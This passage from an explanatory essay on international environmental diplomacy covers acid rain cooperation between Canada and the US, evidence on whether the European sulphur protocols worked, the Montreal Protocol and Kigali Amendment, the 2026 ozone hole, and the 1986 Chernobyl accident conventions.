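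A later study by the economists Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta found little difference between the Oslo limits and the results of a simulation in which each country considered only its own costs and benefits. The model therefore did not lead governments to do much more than their own interests justified. The method's main achievement may have been to give governments a common basis for setting unequal duties, which they would otherwise have had to negotiate one by one.

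### Canada's campaign in Washington

Canada had much the same problem as Norway, but with one powerful neighbour. Roughly half the acid that fell on eastern Canada came from the United States, much of it from coal-fired power stations in the Midwest. In August 1980 the two governments signed a memorandum of intent to negotiate an agreement. President Ronald Reagan took office five months later, and his administration answered Canadian requests by saying that scientists needed to learn more before anyone paid for controls. Joint working groups confirmed in early 1983 that the problem was serious, but the United States continued with a ten-year research programme. Hans Martin, a Canadian government scientist, writes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book that Canada promoted the 30% Club partly because it hoped the United States would join.

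Canadian campaigners as well as diplomats lobbied in Washington. In 1981 environmental groups, anglers, cottage owners and tourist businesses formed the Canadian Coalition on Acid Rain. Its leaders, Adele Hurley and Michael Perley, opened an office in Washington and registered as lobbyists for a foreign interest. They had American allies, because acid rain was also killing fish in New York and New England. In 1983 the US Justice Department demanded that two Canadian films on acid rain carry a label identifying them as political propaganda, which gave the films a good deal of publicity.

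Bills to control acid rain failed in Congress throughout the 1980s. Robert Byrd, the Senate Democratic leader, opposed them and represented West Virginia, a coal state. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the Midwest, replaced Byrd as leader, and George H. W. Bush, who had promised action on acid rain, became president. These changes in leadership explain the timing of the eventual legislation better than the coalition's lobbying, though the coalition had helped keep attention on the issue for eight years. Canada had also strengthened its case in 1985, when the federal government and the eastern provinces agreed to halve their own emissions.

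The Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 aimed to cut annual American sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Power stations had to hold a permit for each ton they emitted and could buy and sell permits, so the cuts would happen where they were cheapest. Unlike the RAINS method, permit trading treated every ton alike, wherever it landed. In the three-country example, trading would have cut emissions first in Country C, where cuts help the lakes least. This mattered less in practice because many of the largest and cheapest American cuts were in the Midwest, upwind of the damaged lakes.

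Canada and the United States signed their Air Quality Agreement in March 1991. It mostly formalized cuts that each country had already adopted at home, and added joint reporting and advance notice of new pollution sources near the border. The treaty therefore accounts for little of the American reductions. The coalition, whose success was the American law, closed down soon afterwards.

### Did the European protocols cause the cuts?

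As the Soviet gas plans show, perfect compliance with the Helsinki Protocol is weak evidence that the protocol reduced emissions, because countries could ratify it when they already expected to meet its target. Several economists and political scientists have tried to separate the protocol's effect from this selection effect by comparing countries that ratified it with countries that did not.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, used data from 19 European countries between 1980 and 1994 to test whether emissions fell further in countries that ratified the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, after allowing for the fact that countries choose whether to ratify. They found that ratifiers had made significant cuts, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

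A larger study was less conclusive. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, followed 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol lowered emissions by 3.1 percent a year, or about 22 percent between 1986 and 1993, but the margin of error ran from a cut of about 7 percent a year to a rise of 1 percent. To see how easily chance could produce such a result, they assigned 1,000 imaginary protocols to countries at random. The real protocol's estimated effect stood out under some methods of random assignment but not others. In the published version, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) allowed each country's emissions to follow a separate curved trend and found no significant effect. With so few countries and so much variation, this is weak evidence that the effect was zero.

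Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, objects that if a treaty gradually bends a country's emissions downwards, a curved trend will absorb the effect the researchers are looking for. Isaksen instead compared each ratifying country with a weighted mix of non-ratifying countries whose earlier emissions had followed a similar path. Some of these countries were outside Europe, where the convention was less likely to have influenced them. Isaksen also left out Germany and most of the former communist countries because of the upheavals there. In 1990, the ratifiers' sulphur emissions were 22 percent below those of their comparison groups.

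This result depends heavily on the starting date. When Isaksen counted from 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. The whole gap had opened by 1985, the year governments signed the protocol. Isaksen attributes this to governments acting early because they knew that cuts made after 1980 would count. But the Nordic countries proposed that base year only in 1983, and some of the early cuts had other causes. France, for example, was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power under a programme begun after the 1973 oil crisis. Isaksen acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to ratify. The estimate is better evidence for an effect of the wider convention than of the 30 percent target, but it is not conclusive for either.

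In the Sofia Protocol of 1988, 25 countries agreed to hold their nitrogen oxide emissions at the 1987 level from the end of 1994. Wettestad reports that by 1993 they had cut emissions by only 4 percent overall. Twelve of the countries also pledged a 30 percent cut by 1998, but according to Byrne only three achieved it. In *A Tale of Two Collectives*, Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) tested a model of sulphur and nitrogen oxide emissions on 25 European countries, taking account of where the pollution lands. A country whose sulphur falls mostly on itself has more reason to cut it. The model explained the sulphur cuts well but the nitrogen cuts less well.

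One likely reason is that most sulphur comes from a limited number of power stations and factories, while much of the nitrogen comes from millions of vehicles. Sulphur also tends to land closer to where it is emitted. As Isaksen points out, the study covers only countries that were subject to the protocols, so it helps to explain why sulphur was the easier problem but cannot show what would have happened without a treaty.

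### Shared figures and public pressure

Defenders of the convention argue that it worked by publishing figures that embarrassed polluters and by teaching governments about their own losses, even if the Helsinki target forced few countries to act. The political scientist Marc Levy called this "tote-board diplomacy" in 1993, after boards that publicly display a running tally. Members reported their emissions regularly, and di Primio (1996) examined the reporting system, which specialists widely regarded as among the most successful of its kind. Byrne credits the 30% Club with shaming governments that held back.

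If this account is right, comparisons between parties and non-parties will miss much of the effect, because countries outside the protocol saw the same figures and faced the same criticism. Britain's 37 percent cut would count as evidence that the protocol made no difference, even if pressure through the convention had helped produce it. Isaksen's use of countries outside Europe reduces this problem.

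Britain's record does not prove that shaming worked either, because the European Community adopted binding limits for large power stations in 1988 and British industry was using less coal for its own reasons. The argument about learning is stronger. West Germany changed its policy when it came to believe its own forests were dying, and the work on critical loads later led many other governments to look for damage at home. But much of the testimony about the convention's influence comes from people who helped run it, and the contributors to Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book admit that they may not be impartial.

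### Emissions and lakes since the 1990s

The convention now has 51 parties and eight protocols. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 covers sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds. A 2012 amendment added fine particles, because concern had moved from lakes to human health. The European Commission thought the original limits so weak that it declined to sign. The European Union adopted stricter limits in its own law in 2001.

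Sulphur emissions have fallen much further than negotiators asked for in 1985. AirClim, a Swedish clean-air group, estimates that sulphur dioxide emissions from land-based sources in Europe fell by nearly 90 percent between 1980 and 2019. Grennfelt and colleagues report that emissions fell by around 80 percent in both the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2015. European emissions of ammonia, which come mainly from farms, had fallen by only 20 to 30 percent.

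The lakes have recovered much more slowly. In Norway the damaged area kept growing while European emissions fell, and Wettestad reports that it peaked in 1995 at more than 110,000 square kilometres, about a third of the mainland. Decades of acid rain had stripped the soil of calcium, which weathering rock replaces very slowly, so streams can stay acidic long after the rain has become less acidic. Grennfelt and colleagues expect the effects of past emissions to last for decades more. Meanwhile, Sweden has kept fish alive in thousands of lakes by adding lime to the water.

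## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries stopped nearly all use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, and developing countries were due to follow by 2010. They cooperated even though free riding should have been more tempting than it was with acid rain. Sulphur from a power station lands mostly on the countries downwind, but CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere within a few years and affect the ozone layer in the same way whichever country releases them.

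### The spray can campaign

Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs in 1928 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in *Nature* that CFCs were stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. The same chlorine atom can repeat this many thousands of times, destroying another ozone molecule each time.

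Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974, Molina and Rowland predicted a loss of this ozone, but nobody had yet observed one.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, petitioned that November for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use and were easy to replace. Many shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants or pump sprays. In 1975 the company that made Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban. The federal government banned them in most spray cans from 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. The European Community only asked its members to cut CFC use in spray cans by 30 percent and to add no production capacity.

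In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the political scientist Robert Falkner describes how CFC producers and their customers fought regulation and tried to discredit the science. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. For some years the evidence seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Meanwhile, makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics bought more CFCs for uses that consumers could not easily boycott, such as cleaning circuit boards, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

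### A weak convention and a strong lawsuit

Governments began negotiating in 1981 under the UN Environment Programme. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, which most of them had already banned at home. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories room to produce more. Either rule would have required almost no change from the countries proposing it.

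Delegates could not agree on limits, so the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, did not include any. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), it calls for cooperation on monitoring, research and data exchange but does not require anyone to use less of the ozone-depleting chemicals. Like the acid rain convention of 1979, it was a framework convention, and delegates agreed to keep working on a protocol.

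Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted such a hole. In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments through the hole and showed that chlorine was the cause, but they announced their results only after governments had signed the protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had relied on models of the global ozone layer and had not discussed Antarctica. The hole still alarmed the public and politicians, who no longer saw ozone loss as a distant prediction.

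A 1977 law required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere. The EPA announced plans for further controls in 1980 but did not follow through, so the Natural Resources Defense Council sued in 1984. Under the settlement, the agency had to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate.

Because of the lawsuit, officials expected that if the talks failed, the courts would make the EPA impose cuts on American companies while their foreign competitors carried on as before. In declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group at George Washington University, the State Department warned of "unilateral U.S. controls". Even American companies that disliked all regulation now had a reason to prefer a treaty. American threats to act alone had also led to the tanker equipment rules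 of the 1970s, but this time much of the threat came from campaigners.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont announced in 1986 that it supported an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. Falkner writes that the announcement destroyed the industry's united front. Many observers suspected that DuPont expected to profit, because a treaty would create a market for substitutes and the company was well placed to invent them. It had spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s and resumed the research in 1986. It spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry.

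The timing does not fit this theory very well. DuPont had no finished substitute for the main refrigerant in 1986. In 1988 the industry still did not expect commercial quantities of the leading candidate, HFC-134a, until 1993. DuPont had asked only for a limit on growth. In early March 1988, six months after the signing in Montreal, its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. On 15 March a large panel of scientists reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and nine days later DuPont promised to end production.

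A company that had planned to profit from a ban would probably not have resisted one for so long. The threat of US-only rules better explains DuPont's decision in 1986, and the new science better explains its decision in 1988. Profit mattered more once the company knew that CFCs were finished and had to decide how quickly to replace them. It also helped that CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

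### The fight in the Reagan administration

Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986. The State Department and the EPA wanted to reduce CFCs in stages by as much as 95 percent. In early 1987 Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, with officials from several departments and the White House budget office, began to question the science and the cost. In February Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* writer on a White House fellowship, warned in a memo that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party. Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet group handling the issue, seems to have sympathised with Hodel.

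Hodel's side particularly objected to the 30 percent cut that would follow an initial cut of 20 percent. The State Department and the EPA replied that a treaty with only the 20 percent cut might be worse than none, because governments would think they had done enough.

In May the Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical of regulation, circulated its analysis. The council estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would avert about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives, about 7 percent of the total, and the economists judged that it was worth its cost too. They left out cataracts, non-fatal skin cancers and all benefits unrelated to health. The estimates were less certain than such exact figures suggest, because they depended on forecasts of CFC use and skin cancer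 over several generations.

Late that month newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to regulation. Hodel said the reports distorted his views, but environmental groups made good use of them.

President Ronald Reagan met the cabinet group on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The documents do not show why. Benedick gave most of the credit to Secretary of State George Shultz, who had pressed to take the dispute to the president. The National Security Archive thinks the economists' analysis must also have played a major role, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives.

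### Why acting alone paid

The economists' figures help explain why ozone was an easier problem than most. Suppose the benefits in those figures came from cuts by every country, while the costs were only those of the United States, which used roughly 30 percent of the world's CFCs. If its own cuts produced 30 percent of the benefit, the United States would still have gained about $30 for every dollar it spent. In one version of the ten-country example, each country also gained by cutting alone, but the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost.

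In 1988 the EPA estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would fall to $1,373 billion, still about 65 times the cost. These estimates count deaths far into the future and value each life at millions of dollars. But the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the estimated benefits were fifty times too high.

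The treaty was still valuable, because the EPA expected American cuts alone to do little more than delay the damage. If other countries had kept producing ozone-depleting chemicals freely, the ozone layer would have been in almost as bad a state by 2100 as with no controls at all.

With most shared hazards, a country has little reason to act without a treaty. The United States had reason to protect the ozone layer even without one, and needed the Montreal Protocol mainly to get other countries to act. This is one reason the protocol's design could not simply be repeated for carbon dioxide.

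The Montreal Protocol also raises the problem of the selection effect. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries were ready to make most of their late-1980s cuts voluntarily. That is plausible for the early years, when rich countries were replacing CFCs in spray cans and other products where they could do so cheaply. It is less plausible for the complete phase-out that followed, or for developing countries. Most developing countries used few CFCs, wanted cheap refrigerators and had more urgent problems than skin cancer several decades away, so the treaty needed other ways to bring them in.

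### Cuts that tighten

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. Rich countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent and finally to 50 percent of that level. They would also freeze their use of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The protocol weighted each CFC by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys and limited the weighted total, so a country could start with whichever gas was cheapest to replace. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11.

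These cuts were too small to let the ozone layer recover, but the parties could tighten them without writing a new treaty. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Speeding up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers requires only an adjustment. Adjustments take effect automatically, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The treaty allows two-thirds of the parties to pass an adjustment that binds all of them, so a government that ratified in 1988 had accepted in advance that the others might later require more of it. In practice, the parties have always decided by consensus.

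| Meeting | CFCs in rich countries | Halons in rich countries | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by 1998–99 | Freeze from 1992 | |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End by 2000 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 1994 | HCFCs, HBFCs, methyl bromide |

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN Environment Programme during the talks, called this approach "start and strengthen", according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. Experience with easy cuts would give governments the confidence to accept harder ones. Expert panels have made this easier by reporting regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes are ready. Many members of the technical panel come from the industries concerned, so they know what a factory can do and by when. Governments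 also rely on the panel when deciding on exemptions, such as the one that let patients use asthma inhalers containing CFCs for years after other uses had ended.

### Trade bans and the Multilateral Fund

The protocol forbids its parties to trade in the chemicals with non-parties. It also bars imports of products that contain them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Its limits on consumption further discourage exports to non-parties. A country's consumption is its production plus its imports minus its exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If all 30 tonnes went to a non-party, the exporter's consumption would be 110 tonnes, and it would have to make larger cuts elsewhere.

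Members have good reason to impose this penalty, because it also prevents leakage. To make sure the treaty had enough members for the penalty to be effective, the negotiators delayed the protocol's entry into force until at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, and from then on a country that stayed out risked losing access to most of the market.

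The clearest evidence that the trade ban worked comes from East Asia. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and appliances, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, but it followed the rules to protect its exports. Neither received money from the treaty's fund, so payments cannot explain their decisions.

Under the 1987 terms, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply and could increase their use in the meantime. The Chinese and Indian governments still refused to join unless rich countries helped pay for the change. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the incremental cost of compliance, such as the extra amount a refrigerator factory has to spend to switch to another coolant. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

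### When a country breaks the rules

In 1992 the parties set up an Implementation Committee of ten countries to examine cases of non-compliance and recommend what to do. The committee usually asks a country for a plan and a timetable, and it can recommend help as well as penalties. Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline because its economy had collapsed. Donors paid to close its factories, while the parties restricted its exports. Russia ended production in 2000, four years late but probably much sooner than if the parties had expelled it.

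For decades the parties threatened to suspend a country's trading rights under the treaty but never did. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, substitutes that still do some damage to ozone. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes this as the first such suspension. At the same meeting the parties failed to agree on the committee's membership, so they had to hold an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 to settle it.

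### Who set the pace?

Many writers describe the protocol as technology-forcing. On this view, governments set deadlines before substitutes existed, and industry invented the substitutes because it had to. Falkner accepts that this is partly true but argues that firms did a good deal to set the pace. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they depended on the chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. Falkner calls the firms' influence "technological power".

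Progress was fastest where CFCs were easy to replace or where large customers wanted them replaced. Makers of spray cans switched quickly because they faced few technical obstacles. In refrigeration, the chemical companies worked closely with their customers and had more influence over what replaced CFCs. The rules were the same for all these industries, so Falkner looks to business strategy and market structure to explain the differences between them.

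The companies' choices also shaped what governments asked for. Several producers tested CFC substitutes for toxicity together while competing to sell them. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded production of HCFCs while developing HFCs, which contain no chlorine. The British company ICI concentrated on HFCs and told its government that customers could largely skip HCFCs as an intermediate step. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, but the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, was more cautious.

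DuPont's research budget is the best evidence that the prospect of regulation led companies to look for CFC substitutes. The company spent heavily in the late 1970s, when regulation seemed likely, and revived its programme in 1986, when it seemed likely again. DuPont had little reason to develop a more expensive refrigerant while customers could go on buying CFCs. Governments therefore strongly influenced whether companies looked for substitutes, while companies largely decided which ones to sell and how soon.

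Governments had to deal with the consequences of the industry's choices. Scientists had warned by 1988 that the best-known HCFC might prove unacceptable, but officials and companies wanted substitutes quickly and largely ignored the warning. In 1992 Greenpeace showed that there was an alternative by commissioning a struggling East German factory to build a refrigerator cooled by propane and butane. Established manufacturers warned that it might catch fire, but soon began selling similar models. Most new household refrigerators now use hydrocarbons of this kind.

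### New CFC-11 from eastern China

By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped producing CFCs for almost all purposes. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Scientists can predict the decline by accounting for the decades the chemical takes to break down and for leaks from old foam and equipment. After 2012 the decline had slowed by about half. The best explanation was that someone was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year, even though governments were reporting almost no production.

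Montzka's team could say only that the source was probably in East Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. They preferred it because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes and made good insulation. In 2019 an international team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace about 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but most of the world had no station close enough to detect the emissions.

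The Chinese government questioned the size of the estimates, but it inspected factories, destroyed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. Other parties pressed it for information without formally declaring it in breach. In 2021 two teams reported that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019 and that global emissions had fallen sharply. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

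Enforcement succeeded because scientists did not have to rely on what governments reported. As with fallout, the emissions drifted across borders, so scientists could detect the violation without permission to inspect a Chinese factory. A few well-placed stations made it possible to find the source, but the illegal production had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned that the ozone monitoring network was shrinking and losing its ability to track the long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

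A similar discrepancy in HFC-23 emissions is still unexplained. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas, produced mainly as a by-product of making another refrigerant. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that global emissions remain well above what countries declare. The parties have asked for more measurements and analysis of the gap.

### The Kigali Amendment and its money

HFCs do not harm ozone, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the protocol (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026). Governments agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. They used the ozone treaty partly because it already had the rules, experts and fund they needed.

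Under the Kigali Amendment, rich countries will cut their use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Developing countries have later deadlines. India, for instance, must freeze its use in 2028, make a first cut of 10 percent in 2032 and reach 85 percent in 2047. Full compliance could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, with support from American chemical companies that sold the next generation of refrigerants. A ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment will begin in 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

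Raising money for the fund has become harder. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's technical panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, which allAfrica breaks down into $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier rounds.

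The fund will therefore have at most 57 percent of what the panel thought necessary. Donors disputed the panel's figures. The United States and Australia had argued in July that the previous round of funding far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the large sum left over gives their argument some support. The dispute supports Scott Barrett's doubts about what keeps rich countries paying, since the protocol has no penalty for a donor that gives less.

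### The large ozone hole of 2026

The Antarctic ozone hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September 2026, its largest extent in a decade. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) ranks it seventh largest in 48 years by average area over the season. The 2025 hole had been unusually small.

Weather accounts for most of the difference between the two years. Each winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in the cold stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Weather systems from lower in the atmosphere normally disturb the vortex, but in August and September 2026 they were weak, so the vortex stayed large and ozone loss lasted longer.

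The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere is a better measure of the long-term trend than the size of one year's hole. Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026) reports that chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chlorine were still at its 2000 level. The hole has also been forming later in the season, another sign of recovery. The European Space Agency found the hole relatively shallow for its size.

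The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists estimated that Antarctic ozone would recover in the 2070s. The core report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

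In 2009, Newman and colleagues estimated the protocol's effect by modelling a world without it. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. This probably overstates the treaty's effect, because the United States was already likely to regulate CFCs and other governments would surely have acted as the damage grew. But American controls alone would have achieved little in the long run, and it is hard to see how separate national laws would have ended production in nearly every country by 2010.

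The largest known gap in the treaty is an exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators expected feedstock use to decline and thought only about 0.5 percent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that found feedstock use had instead grown 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent was escaping. At that rate, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 and postponed a decision.

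## Chernobyl and the accident conventions of 1986

No treaty talks on nuclear accidents were under way when a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. By contrast, governments had already been negotiating over the ozone layer for four years when scientists reported the Antarctic hole. Five months after the explosion, governments had agreed on two binding treaties. One covers warning other countries about an accident and the other covers helping a country after an accident, but neither requires anyone to run a reactor safely.

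### From Forsmark to Vienna

The explosion and fire released radioactive material that winds carried across much of Europe, but the Soviet government told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, a monitor at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected radioactivity on workers passing through it. Jensen and Lindhe report in *Monitoring the fallout* that the station evacuated part of its site before it became clear that levels had risen all along Sweden's east coast. A Swedish analyst traced the source to the south-west of the Soviet Union. When the Swedish embassy asked, Moscow denied that there had been an accident, according to the Kyiv Post. After six hours of such denials, Time reported, a newsreader on Soviet television read out a four-sentence statement, nearly three days after the explosion.

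Western leaders were angry about the delay. On 2 May the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked whether countries should have to report nuclear accidents in detail, and said it was an illusion to think they could hide them (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Three days later the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention "with the least possible delay", in a statement reproduced by the Reagan Library (1986). The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also called for an international system to make nuclear energy safer.

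On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene a drafting group. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both draft conventions by consensus. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed the same day.

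The treaty on warnings took effect on 27 October 1986 and the one on assistance the following February. The first needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent simply by signing. The comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996, which has much stricter conditions for taking effect, is still not in force.

### What the two treaties require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities and the transport of nuclear material. A country that has an accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather and the readings from its monitors.

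The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for safety in another country. The convention gives no figure for how large a release must be to matter, so the government of the country that had the accident makes the first judgement. The Netherlands wanted countries to report, at least voluntarily, any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the conference referred this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board. The conference also left accidents with nuclear weapons out of the duty to report, although the five countries with acknowledged arsenals promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

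The notification convention might not have made much difference in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, said officials had been slow to disclose the accident because they had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would leave the country. They could have offered the same excuse under the convention.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so the wording of the notification convention may not have required Russia to report anything.

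Under the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a country can ask other parties or the IAEA for experts, equipment or medical treatment for its people. The others must answer promptly, but they can refuse or charge for their help. Much of the text deals with questions that could delay a rescue team, such as who directs it and who pays if it causes damage. The country asking for help must protect the team from arrest and lawsuits over its work, unless it opted out of that duty when it joined.

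Neither treaty provides compensation for contamination. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in spoiled food. The Soviet Union refused to consider paying, arguing that the restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for deciding who was liable. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) for the conference reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

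### Why it took only five months

Chernobyl had clearly harmed other countries, and within hours of the Swedish discovery nobody disputed where the fallout had come from. Governments could also negotiate at the IAEA, which employed nuclear specialists and lawyers. The Soviet Union was already a member, so neither side in the Cold War had to accept a forum created by the other.

Much of the drafting was already done. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes two earlier attempts. In the 1960s the IAEA worked on a treaty about emergency assistance but gave it up as unattainable. After an American reactor accident in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention, but governments decided to start with voluntary guidelines because a convention would take too long. The IAEA issued the guidelines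 in 1984 and 1985, and the Soviet Union helped write those on reporting accidents. When a reporter asked Blix what difference the new convention would have made at Chernobyl, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

The new obligation was also easy to accept. Unlike a cut in pollution, a promise to report accidents requires almost nothing of a government until one happens, and then the government gives up a secret that its neighbours' instruments would probably expose within days. No country had to close a reactor or admit foreign inspectors. The convention has no penalties, but it did not require much that a government would want to refuse.

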